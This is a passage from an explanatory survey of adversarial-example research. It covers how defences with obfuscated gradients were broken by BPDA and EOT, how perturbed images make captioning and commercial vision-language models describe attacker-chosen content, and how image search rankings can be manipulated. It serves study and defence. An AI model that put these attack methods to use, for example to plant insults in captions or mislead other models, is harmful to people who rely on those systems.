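Several researchers had proposed protecting classifiers by randomly resizing or cropping each picture before classifying it. An attacker can also use EOT against this defence, by averaging over the resizing and cropping just as with any other random transformation.

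### How a defence can hide its gradients

In 2018 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 13 papers on defences. Nine of them claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but offered no mathematical proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine defences, each under the conditions set in its own paper. The attacker knew the weights and the defence, but not the outcome of the defence's random choices.

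Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the authors' term for a kind of gradient masking in which the defence's design guarantees that the gradient will be useless. In other networks, gradient masking results from training. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) has adopted the distinction.

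A shattered gradient is one that is missing or incorrect. This may happen because a defence includes a step that has no useful slope, such as rounding, or one that causes numerical errors. Attackers can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which replaces the step with a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or in a transformation of the input. A gradient computed for one random draw may point in a poor direction for the next, so an attacker can use Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many draws.

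Exploding and vanishing gradients arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in. The slope of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its steps, so a hundred steps with a slope of 0.5 give about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred with a slope of 1.5 give about $4 \times 10^{17}$. The attacker can avoid the chain by searching over a different variable. Suppose the defence $g$ cleans a picture by replacing it with the nearest one that a generator $h$ can produce from a list of numbers $z$. Any picture $h(z)$ is already clean, so $g$ should leave it unchanged. An attacker who searches over $z$ instead of over pixels therefore doesn't need to compute a gradient through $g$. Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack used the same kind of substitution to keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

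### Attacking a defence that rounds pixel values

A defence might round every pixel to the nearest of five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) before the image is classified, in the hope of removing small perturbations.

A pixel with a value of 0.60 rounds to 0.50. If the attacker raises it to 0.61, it still rounds to 0.50, so the loss doesn't change. The slope of the rounding step is zero everywhere except at the few points where the result jumps, where it is undefined. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is the classifier's gradient times the slope of the rounding. Even if the classifier's gradient at this pixel is 2, the product is $2 \times 0 = 0$. The gradient is zero for every pixel, so projected gradient descent doesn't move from its starting point.

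BPDA computes the output and the gradient differently. On the forward pass, which computes the output, it keeps the real rounding. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, it pretends that rounding returns its input unchanged. That function, the identity, has a slope of 1 and is never far from the truth, since no pixel moves by more than 0.125. For a defence $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, this amounts to

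$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker rounds the picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded picture, and applies that gradient to the unrounded one. For the example pixel the gradient is now $2 \times 1 = 2$, so the attacker moves the pixel up. With steps of 0.01, it goes to 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63. The first two steps don't change the rounded value, but at 0.63 the pixel rounds to 0.75 instead of 0.50. The defence has enlarged the attacker's change of 0.03 to 0.25, and the loss rises by roughly $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$.

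A pixel at 0.52 could not move that far with a budget of 0.04. But if pixel values are spread evenly, about a third of them lie within 0.04 of a jump, and about half of those need to move toward it. That is roughly one pixel in six, or thousands of pixels in a photograph.

The stand-in in BPDA can be any function that has a usable gradient and resembles the real step, not just the identity. It must replace the real step only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. Because every gradient is slightly wrong, the attack often needs more iterations than usual.

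### The nine defences

The table gives the share of pictures that the model still classified correctly under the new attacks. The first seven rows are the defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. A budget of 0.031 means each colour value may change by up to about 3% of the brightness range. The paper divides its $L_2$ distances by the number of pixels.

| Defence | What it does | Data set | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
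|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags pictures whose distances to their neighbours look unusual | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | ImageNet | 0.005 ($L_2$) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 0% |
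| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a more probable one close to it | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with the nearest one that a generator can produce | MNIST | 0.005 ($L_2$) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the network on adversarial examples made against it | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 47% |
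| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($L_\infty$) | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partially broken. Calling PixelDefend completely broken is fair even with its 9% accuracy, because random guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes would score about 10%.

Thermometer encoding, which had looked like the biggest advance, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, combined this with adversarial training and reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attack then known, when the previous best was 50.00%. The encoding shatters the gradient because its digits switch abruptly between zero and one. BPDA replaced each switch with a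 gradual ramp on the backward pass and cut the combined defence's accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. This is probably because the network was trained on adversarial examples from a weaker attack, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

The input transformations included the kind of rounding described above, JPEG compression, and "quilting", which rebuilds a picture from small patches of other pictures. Their inventors had measured over 60% accuracy for the best one. BPDA with the identity function overcame rounding and compression, EOT overcame cropping, and quilting required both. The attack then produced its target label every time. The inventors replied that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

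Random resizing and padding gives each picture one of 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its inventors had tested this defense against an attack that used a small fixed set of these combinations, and measured 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on a much larger set as "computationally impossible". EOT draws a fresh sample of combinations at every step instead of using the full set. It reduced accuracy to zero, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten.

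Athalye and colleagues defeated the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality without designing their attack to evade it. They made high-confidence adversarial examples, a kind Carlini and Wagner had introduced, and the detector classified 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures. The detector's inventors replied that they had proposed the measure to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. But their paper had also reported an attack on the detector that never succeeded, which readers could easily take as evidence of robustness.

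Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) resisted attack best. It trains a generator on unaltered pictures. To classify a new picture, it uses gradient descent to search for the closest match the generator can produce, and gives that match to the classifier. Samangouei and colleagues listed as an advantage that this search makes gradient-based white-box attacks difficult. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner first searched among the generator's own pictures. They always found one that looked like the original digit but got a different label, and the change was less than one and a half times as large as the change needed to fool an undefended network. So the generator's pictures include adversarial examples, and even a perfect version of the defence would not stop them.

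In practice, Defense-GAN's search doesn't find the exact match, and this error often undoes the attack. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of the digits, with changes up to 2.7 times the average needed against an undefended network. It is unclear how far this result applies to other data, because Defense-GAN's inventors did not claim that it works on CIFAR-10.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both train on adversarial examples. The attacks did not refute either paper's claims, but the defences differ greatly in strength. With a budget of 0.015, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues keeps more than 70% accuracy, against 15% for the cascade version. At 0.031 it keeps only 47% on a set of tiny photographs, although it is the best of the nine defences. It also protects mainly against the kind of change it was trained on, here $L_\infty$. Adding PixelDefend did not improve it.

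### An attack that needed correcting

One of the nine results was wrong in its details. It concerned stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off neurons at random, sparing those with strong activations, and averages the network's answers over many runs. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, report that the 2018 attack had targeted a faulty implementation of this defence. Carlini had written that implementation, and Guneet Dhillon is one of the defence's inventors.

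The copy left out the averaging. Carlini had doubled the number of random draws that decide which neurons survive, to keep the copy's accuracy on normal pictures at about 83%. An average neuron survived about 86% of the time instead of 63%, so the defence had much less randomness than its inventors intended.

The 2018 attack mostly failed against a correct copy of the defence. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it reached its target label on less than half of the pictures. But adversarial examples made on the same network without the defence succeeded 70% of the time, which suggested that the defence was only hiding the gradient. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used BPDA in a new way, keeping the random pruning on the forward pass and leaving it out of the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

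The original conclusion about the defence was therefore correct, although the evidence first given for it was flawed. The mistake was discovered only because the code for both papers was public. The erratum also warns that BPDA does not always help, since a wrong gradient often weakens an attack.

The other results have some protection against such errors. In their conference talk, the three attackers said they had first reproduced each defence's claims against the weaker attacks in its own paper, and had then shown their results to the inventors. That check did not catch the faulty copy.

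### Five warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect masked gradients:

1. Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack is stronger in principle, so its search has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, even though a white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows.
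3. An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed. Such an attacker could replace the picture with a different one, so no classifier should survive.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none.
5. A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, although it permits every perturbation that the smaller one did.

Several of the defence papers had already reported such results without stating the conclusion. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training was 80% accurate against its inventors' white-box attack but 67% accurate against adversarial examples transferred from another network. An attack that could change the image by any amount fooled the weakest version of Defense-GAN on 30% of digits and the strongest on less than 5%.

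Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masked gradients, but other researchers began to use it as a test that a defence could pass. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, describe comparing white-box and black-box attacks as the typical way to tell real robustness from obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that treat the five signs as a checklist and present a defence that passes all five checks but still relies on masked gradients.

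The defence, Parametric Noise Injection, adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its inventors had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them with ten steps of projected gradient descent. Against the noisy networks they also ran a version that averages the gradient over several draws of the noise at each step, as EOT does. These are the accuracies with noise in the weights:

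| Network and budget | No noise | Noise, ordinary attack | Noise, attack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seems to help until the attacker averages it out, and then the noisy network does worse than the plain one. The remaining robustness comes from the adversarial training. The DeiT-S networks kept a small advantage against a single-step attack with EOT, but that attack is weaker and used only five draws. One counterexample is enough to show that a defence can pass the checklist and still be unsound. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with EOT to the checks, but concede that even this may miss some cases.

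When the signs do appear, they are still grounds for suspicion. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence accepted at a leading security conference. The defence's published figures already showed that something had gone wrong with its evaluation. The cause was a bug in the test code, and after Carlini changed one line, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. The inventors responded by proposing an extra component to block the attack, but that component would itself need testing with an adaptive attack.

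## Can a changed image make a model describe something else?

Attackers who knew everything about one captioning model could make it write almost any caption it was capable of by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. Commercial models that describe images also misdescribe altered ones, even though attackers can't see their weights. Reported success rates for those models depend heavily on what the researchers count as success.

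### How a captioning model writes a sentence

The captioning models of the 2010s have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is usually a convolutional network taken from an image classifier. The decoder is a recurrent network that turns the encoder's output into a sentence one word at a time. At each step, it combines the previous word with its internal state, which depends on the picture and the words so far. It then computes a logit for every word in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The model picks a probable word and feeds it into the next step, until it picks a symbol that marks the end of the sentence.

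The probability of a caption $S$ for a picture $x'$ is therefore a product of word probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(S \mid x') = \sum_t \log P(S_t \mid x', S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}).$$

Attacking a captioning model like a classifier, with every possible caption as a class, fails for two reasons, according to *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). First, there are far too many classes. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ strings of ten words, and most of them never occur in training. Second, the classes overlap in meaning, so a switch from one correct caption to another would count as a successful attack.

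### Aiming at a whole sentence

The attack by Chen and colleagues, Show-and-Fool, keeps Carlini and Wagner's method of minimising the size of the perturbation plus $c$ times a loss. It applies their logit margin to each word of the target caption and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{t} \max\Big(-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\Big).$$

Here $z_t^{(k)}$ is the logit of word $k$ at position $t$, $S_t$ is the word the attacker wants there, and $\kappa$ is the lead this word should reach.

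Suppose $\kappa$ is 1 and the attacker wants "bear" at some position. At first "bear" has a logit of 4.0 and its strongest rival, "sign", has 6.5. This position adds $6.5 - 4.0 = 2.5$ to the loss, and the search uses the gradient to change the picture in ways that raise "bear" relative to "sign". Later "bear" has 7.2 and its strongest rival has 6.0. The margin of $-1.2$ is below the floor of $-\kappa = -1$, so the position adds $-1$ to the loss and has no gradient. The search then works on positions where the margin is still above the floor.

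During the search, the decoder receives the words of the target caption instead of its own choices. The logits at the fifth position, for example, are those the model would compute after writing the first four target words. Once every target word has the highest logit at its position, a model that always picks the top word will write the whole target caption.

Chen and colleagues also tried the more obvious loss, the negative logarithm of the caption's probability, and got similar results. The logit margin was decisive against defensive distillation, but this captioning model didn't use that defence.

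### Aiming at keywords

An attacker may only want the caption to mention a dog, in whatever sentence the model likes to build. For a list of keywords $K_1, \dots, K_M$, the loss becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \min_{t}\; \max\Big(-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq K_j} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(K_j)}\Big).$$

For each keyword, the loss is the smallest margin across all positions. If "dog" trails the best word by 5.0 at the first position, 0.8 at the second and 3.1 at the third, the loss is 0.8. The search then works on the second position, where "dog" is closest to becoming the best word.

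The decoder needs words as input here too, but the attacker has no target sentence to supply. The attack therefore starts with the caption of the original image and replaces it every five steps with the model's current caption, in which the keywords should gradually appear.

Two keywords may also compete for the same place. Suppose "dog" is the top word at the second position, where "cat" trails it by 0.3, and "cat" trails the top word at the sixth position by 2.0. The smallest margin for "cat" is 0.3, so the search keeps strengthening "cat" at the second position. The loss is already small, but the sentence can begin with "A dog" or "A cat", not both. Chen and colleagues call this keyword collision and prevent it with a gate, a function applied to each margin $x$ before the minimum:

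$$g_{t,j}(x) = \begin{cases} A & \text{if another keyword is the top word at position } t,\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$A$ is a number much larger than any usual logit, say 10,000. In the example, the second position now counts as 10,000 for "cat", so the minimum moves to 2.0 at the sixth position, and "dog" stays where it is.

### How well Show-and-Fool worked

Chen and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioning model from 2015 whose encoder is the classifier Inception v3. They used 1,000 random pictures from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. The target for each was the caption that the model gave to another random picture. This guaranteed that the model could produce the target, since a captioning model can't produce kinds of sentences that were absent from its training data. The 95.8% in the table therefore applies only to sentences the model can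 produce, not to any sentence an attacker might invent.

The last two rows show attacks on the classifier alone.

| Attack | What counts as success | Success rate | Average $L_2$ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | The exact target sentence | 95.8% | 2.21 |
| One keyword | The caption contains it | 97.1% | 1.59 |
| Two keywords | The caption contains both | 97.5% | 2.36 |
| Three keywords | The caption contains all three | 96.0% | 2.63 |
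| Carlini-Wagner attack on the classifier | The caption contains a word from the target label or a broader category | 22.4% | 2.87 |
| Iterative fast gradient sign method on the classifier | The same | 34.5% | 15.60 |

Pixel values in these experiments run from −1 to 1. For a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size of Inception v3, an $L_2$ change of 2.21 means that a typical colour value moves by about 0.2% of the brightness range. Changes of about this size made the model describe a stop sign as a brown teddy bear on a bed, and a cake as a dog and a cat playing with a frisbee. A search of 1,000 steps took about 38 seconds per picture on one graphics card.

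The three-keyword attack needed a larger perturbation than the attack on one fixed sentence, even though many different sentences contain "dog", "cat" and "frisbee". Chen and colleagues had expected this extra freedom to help, but they also expected the search to be difficult because it has no specific target sentence.

Chen and colleagues then tried the altered pictures on Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioning model that uses the same type of encoder with different weights and can attend to different parts of the picture for each word. The two models word their captions differently even for normal pictures, so they used METEOR and other measures of sentence similarity rather than requiring an exact match. METEOR compares the words in two sentences, allowing for synonyms, and gives a higher score for a closer match.

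For normal pictures, the two models' captions scored 0.300 on METEOR when compared with each other. For altered pictures, the second model's captions scored 0.138 against the target with weak attack settings and 0.232 with strong ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the perturbations transfer easily and that most of the remaining gap comes from the difference between the models. This seems too generous, because the strong settings raised the average $L_2$ change to about 22, roughly ten times what the first model required, and the score still fell short of 0.300. The experiment shows that the second model's captions move toward the target, but not how often they reach it.

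### Where in the encoder to aim

The two attacks on the classifier reached their target label on all 800 ImageNet photographs. When Chen and colleagues passed the same altered photographs to Show-and-Tell, few of the captions matched the target label, even though broader terms also counted, such as "vegetable" or "food" for "broccoli". Small perturbations don't explain the low rates, since both attacks changed the photographs more than Show-and-Fool did to produce a whole caption.

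This is likely because the classifier and the decoder use the encoder's output differently. The classifier's last layer assigns every possible list of features to one of 1,000 labels, so an attack only has to push the picture's features across the boundary between two labels. The decoder uses the features themselves, which may still mostly describe the original picture.

Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, therefore attacked the features. Their attacker knows the encoder but nothing about the decoder, and chooses a target picture instead of a target sentence. A generator network produces a perturbation, and training adjusts the generator to reduce the squared distance between the encoder's features for the altered picture and for the target picture:

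$$\lVert \phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x_{\text{target}}) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the layer of the encoder that feeds the decoder. If the distance were zero, the decoder would receive the same input for both pictures and give them the same caption, whatever its design.

The next table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with the smallest and largest budgets tested. The looser criterion requires a METEOR score above 0.15 between the new caption and the target picture's caption.

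| Model and budget | Exact caption | METEOR above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Tell, smallest | 31.9% | 71.3% |
| Show-and-Tell, largest | 64.1% | 90.1% |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell, smallest | 39.3% | 74.6% |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell, largest | 66.7% | 95.3% |

Aafaq and colleagues give their attack's success rate as 66.7% when comparing it with the two classifier attacks on Show-and-Tell. Their detailed results assign that figure to Show-Attend-and-Tell, so the correct one appears to be 64.1%. This is still nearly twice the better classifier attack's 34.5%, although an exact caption is a much stricter criterion than a mention of food. Show-and-Fool reached 95.8% with a smaller perturbation, but it uses the decoder's gradients. An attacker who knows only the encoder can thus achieve much of that success rate, which matters because developers often build captioning models around a publicly available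 encoder.

The exact criterion may also reject captions that an attacker would accept. One target picture showed a black and white dog next to a bottle, and two captions replaced the original subject with a dog. The one about a dog lying on the ground passed the METEOR test even though it didn't mention the bottle, while the one about a dog looking around with its mouth open failed.

### One pattern for every picture

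Later captioning models replaced the convolutional encoder and recurrent decoder with transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into a grid of small squares, called patches, and computes how much attention each should pay to the others. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacked BLIP, one of these models, using the same perturbation for every picture.

The attack uses 20 photographs to find the patches that most often receive the most attention. It then adjusts the pixels in those patches until the model's loss for a phrase such as "a picture of a balloon" is low on all the photographs. Parekh tested the altered patches on 50 unseen pictures from MSCOCO for each of 11 harmless words. Changing three patches succeeded on average 52% of the time, five patches 84% and seven patches 94%. Seven patches cover about 1.2% of the picture. The rates for offensive words were similar, so someone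 could use the attack to put an insult into the automatic description of a photograph.

Parekh describes the target captions as arbitrary, but the paper does not formally define success. One example, a caption about a balloon with a heart on it, suggests that the target word only had to appear in the caption. The success rates are therefore more comparable to Show-and-Fool's keyword results than to its exact-caption results. The rates also come from a white-box attack on a single model. The attack adapts a method that does not limit how much a pixel inside the chosen patches may change, so the perturbation is closer to an adversarial patch than to an invisible pattern.

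### Commercial models with secret weights

Large vision-language models also have an image encoder, but pass its output to a large language model that can describe the picture at any length. The companies that sell the leading models keep the weights secret, so an attacker can't compute gradients through them. What an attacker can do is match features on surrogate encoders and rely on transfer. The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, a public family of models that give a picture and a fitting text similar embeddings. For a surrogate $f$, the attacker looks for

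$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{f(x+\delta) \cdot f(x_{\text{target}})}{\lVert f(x+\delta)\rVert\, \lVert f(x_{\text{target}})\rVert} \quad\text{such that}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Early attacks of this kind rarely worked on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, noticed that the failed perturbations looked like uniform noise with no recognisable detail. Some models described the altered pictures as blurry or abstract. Their attack, M-Attack, enlarges a random crop of the picture to full size at each step and matches its embedding to that of the target picture or a crop of it. The perturbation then has to resemble the target in many overlapping regions, not just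 as a whole. M-Attack also averages over several surrogate models, so that it doesn't exploit the quirks of one.

Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogate models but the lowest success on the commercial models. The search had overfitted to the surrogates, as iterative attacks on classifiers also tend to do.

M-Attack changed each pixel by at most 16/255, or about 6%, of the brightness range. It succeeded on 95% of 100 pictures against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best earlier attack reached 42%, 48% and 23%. Models that reason at length before answering did no better, with a rate of 94% for OpenAI's o1. Li and colleagues suggest that such models reason only in text, after an image encoder similar to those in other models has already misread the picture.

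### What a judged success means

Because a vision-language model isn't expected to repeat a given sentence word for word, Li and colleagues measured success in two other ways. For the success rates above, the attacked model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and another language model scores how similar the descriptions are. A score above 0.3 counts as a success. For the second measure, people wrote several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". A language model then checked which keywords matched the description of the altered picture, and Li and colleagues reviewed a fifth of its output by hand.

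Judging whether a description is similar in meaning to the target is a looser test than requiring an exact caption, because a description can pass while missing much of the target. On GPT-4o, 95% of the attacks passed the similarity test, but only 82% matched at least one keyword, and 13% matched all of them. So at least 13 of the 100 pictures counted as successes even though their descriptions matched no keywords.

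The similarity test rejects unrelated descriptions. AttackVLM is an early method that hardly works on current models, and its descriptions pass the test at most 2% of the time on GPT-6 Astra. They still match at least one keyword for about 14% of pictures, presumably because words like "man" fit many photographs by chance. A high score on the similarity test is therefore good evidence that the description has moved toward the target, but not that the attacker controls its details.

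### Results on the models of 2026

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in M-Attack. Two crops of the same picture can overlap by more than half and still produce gradients in almost unrelated directions. The surrogate models are vision transformers, which divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so a shift of a few pixels changes the content of every patch. Because M-Attack uses one crop per step, each step largely follows the peculiarities of that crop.

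Their improved version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of several crops in each step, much as Expectation over Transformation averages over changes of view. If each gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of different crops have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, then the variance of the average over $K$ crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

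With four crops and a correlation of 0.2, the bound is $0.25\sigma^2 + 0.15\sigma^2 = 0.40\sigma^2$. More crops lower it further, but never below $0.2\sigma^2$, because averaging can't remove errors that the crops share. The new attack also uses pictures that resemble the target as extra targets, and carries over gradients from earlier steps. These changes raised the cosine similarity between successive gradients from nearly zero to about 0.2.

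The main test in the October 2026 version of the paper used 100 pairs of an original and a target picture, a budget of 16/255, and the same threshold of 0.3. GPT-6.1 Sol judged both the similarity and the keywords. These are the results, with two of M-Attack's earlier ones for comparison:

| Model attacked | Attack | Judged similar | At least one keyword | Over half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
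| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | M-Attack | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | 60% | 69% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack-V2 | 61% | 70% | 48% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 48% |

The original M-Attack reached 40% on each of the two OpenAI models and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the models under attack. It compares descriptions, so the altered pictures can't mislead it directly, but it might score its own phrasing more leniently than another model's.

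The paper's tables give different figures for how vulnerable the OpenAI models are. In its additional experiments, runs with nearly the same settings as the main test give 68% to 69% for GPT-6 Astra and 64% to 69% for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Luna's figure is 76% in the main comparison and 58% in two other tables. The models' answers vary between runs, which may explain part of the difference. The sample of 100 pairs is also small. If the true rate were 60%, chance alone would often produce results anywhere from 50% to 70%.

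Zhao and colleagues also ran the attack on 1,000 pairs, where it succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol. They did not include Claude Sonnet 5.5 in this larger test. These rates are probably the best estimates for the two GPT models with this set of surrogates, but adding two other surrogate models raised the rates on the original 100 pairs to 73% and 75%.

Newer models aren't always harder to fool. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o and 100% on GPT-5 with little reasoning, so OpenAI's models seem to have become more robust since then. Anthropic's have become less robust, with the success rate rising from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The comparison is only rough because GPT-4o judged the results for the older models, but the gaps are large. A model that notices the perturbation can still be fooled. OpenAI's o3, on which the attack succeeded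 98% of the time, sometimes flagged a suspicious area and zoomed in on it, then still gave an answer close to the target picture.

People can sometimes see the changes too. Zhao and colleagues showed participants a mix of altered and clean pictures and asked which were which. With a budget of 16/255, participants spotted 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. With 8/255, they spotted 27%. At that budget, the attack succeeded on 44% of pictures against GPT-6 Astra and 51% against GPT-6.1 Sol. With 4/255, those rates fell to 13% and 20%, but the attack still fooled xAI's Grok 4.7 on 57% of pictures.

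## Can image search be made to return the wrong results?

An image search engine ranks the pictures in a collection by how closely each one matches a query, which may be another picture or a piece of text. An attacker who knows the engine's network can alter a query so that it returns pictures of a chosen kind, or alter a picture so that it moves up or down the ranking. An attacker who doesn't know the network can build the attack on a different one, with mixed results. In 2019 a targeted attack on image search largely failed on a network it hadn't been made for. By 2026 attacks made on one model that matches pictures to captions succeeded in most attempts against other such models.

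### Embeddings, hash codes and rankings

The engine runs every picture in the collection through an encoder in advance and stores the embeddings. When a query $q$ arrives, the engine computes its embedding $f(q)$ and sorts the pictures $c$ by their distance from the query, $d(q,c) = \lVert f(q) - f(c) \rVert$. Some engines use cosine similarity instead.

Comparing long lists of decimal numbers is slow when a collection holds millions of pictures, so many engines use hash codes, which are short strings of bits. In deep hashing, a network gives $K$ numbers for each picture and the engine keeps only their signs, writing 1 for plus and 0 for minus. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions at which they differ. Suppose someone searches with a photograph of a tower:

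| Picture | Code | Distance from the original query | Distance from the altered query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query (the tower) | 10110100 | – | – |
| Another photograph of the tower | 10110110 | 1 | 3 |
| A flower | 10000101 | 3 | 1 |
| Altered query | 10000100 | – | – |

Flipping the third and fourth bits of the query is enough to make the flower the nearest picture. The attacker can't set bits directly, but if the network's third output is 0.2, a perturbation only has to push it below zero to flip the third bit.

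Researchers usually measure search quality by mean average precision (mAP). Precision at a position is the share of relevant pictures among the results up to that point. Average precision is the mean of the precisions at the positions of the relevant pictures. If a query has two relevant pictures, at positions 1 and 4, its average precision is $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$. If an attack pushes them to positions 5 and 10, the average precision falls to $(1/5 + 2/10)/2 = 0.2$. mAP is the mean of average precision over all queries. A simpler measure, recall at 1, is the share of queries for which a correct item comes first.

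An attacker may alter the query, alter a picture already in the collection, or add a new one. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of an advertising company that intercepts queries to promote certain products and a seller who alters their own product's photograph. Altering or adding a picture can affect everyone who uses the collection, rather than the single search affected by an altered query.

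### A flower that searches for a tower

The attacker can also be the user. Search engines may store the pictures that people upload, so someone who wants to know whether a private photograph is circulating online would have to hand it over first. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, proposed searching with a harmless picture, the carrier, which they altered to have the same embedding as the private picture, the target. Their search minimises

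$$1 - h(x)^\top h(x_t) + \lambda \lVert x - x_c \rVert^2,$$

where $x_c$ is the carrier, $x_t$ the target, and $h$ the embedding scaled to length 1, so that the product is the cosine similarity. The second term keeps the result close to the carrier. They mostly set $\lambda$ to zero, because a search that starts from a flower tends to find a solution that still looks like the flower.

When the attackers knew the whole system, flower images altered to stand in for genuine queries worked as well as the genuine queries themselves. On a collection of Paris landmarks, both reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 41.3% with the network AlexNet.

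The attack still worked when the attacker didn't know smaller details of the engine. Engines use different kinds of pooling, the step that condenses the network's many local features into one embedding. An attack designed for one kind lost up to 4.4 percentage points of mAP on the others, while an attack that matched the distribution of the features before pooling lost at most 0.8 points. Resizing weakened attacks more. When the engine shrank pictures to 512 pixels, one attack on the network ResNet18 lost 20.7 of 49.7 points. Tolias and colleagues reduced that loss to 11.9 points by blurring the picture at each step of the attack's search, which removes the fine detail that resizing programs handle differently.

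The attack largely failed on a network it wasn't designed for. The researchers altered flower images using AlexNet and ResNet18 together, then tested them on VGG16. Mean average precision (mAP) fell from 54.0% to 6.6% on Paris landmarks and from 85.7% to 13.1% on a set of holiday photographs. The researchers consider this kind of transfer harder than transfer between classifiers. This is plausible because the attack has to reproduce one particular embedding, and two separately trained networks need not place a picture at the same coordinates.

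### Moving one picture up or down the ranking

Zhou and colleagues wanted to change the position of a chosen picture. A position is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced it with a set of comparisons. To move the picture $c$ to the top for every query in a set $Q$, the attacker minimises

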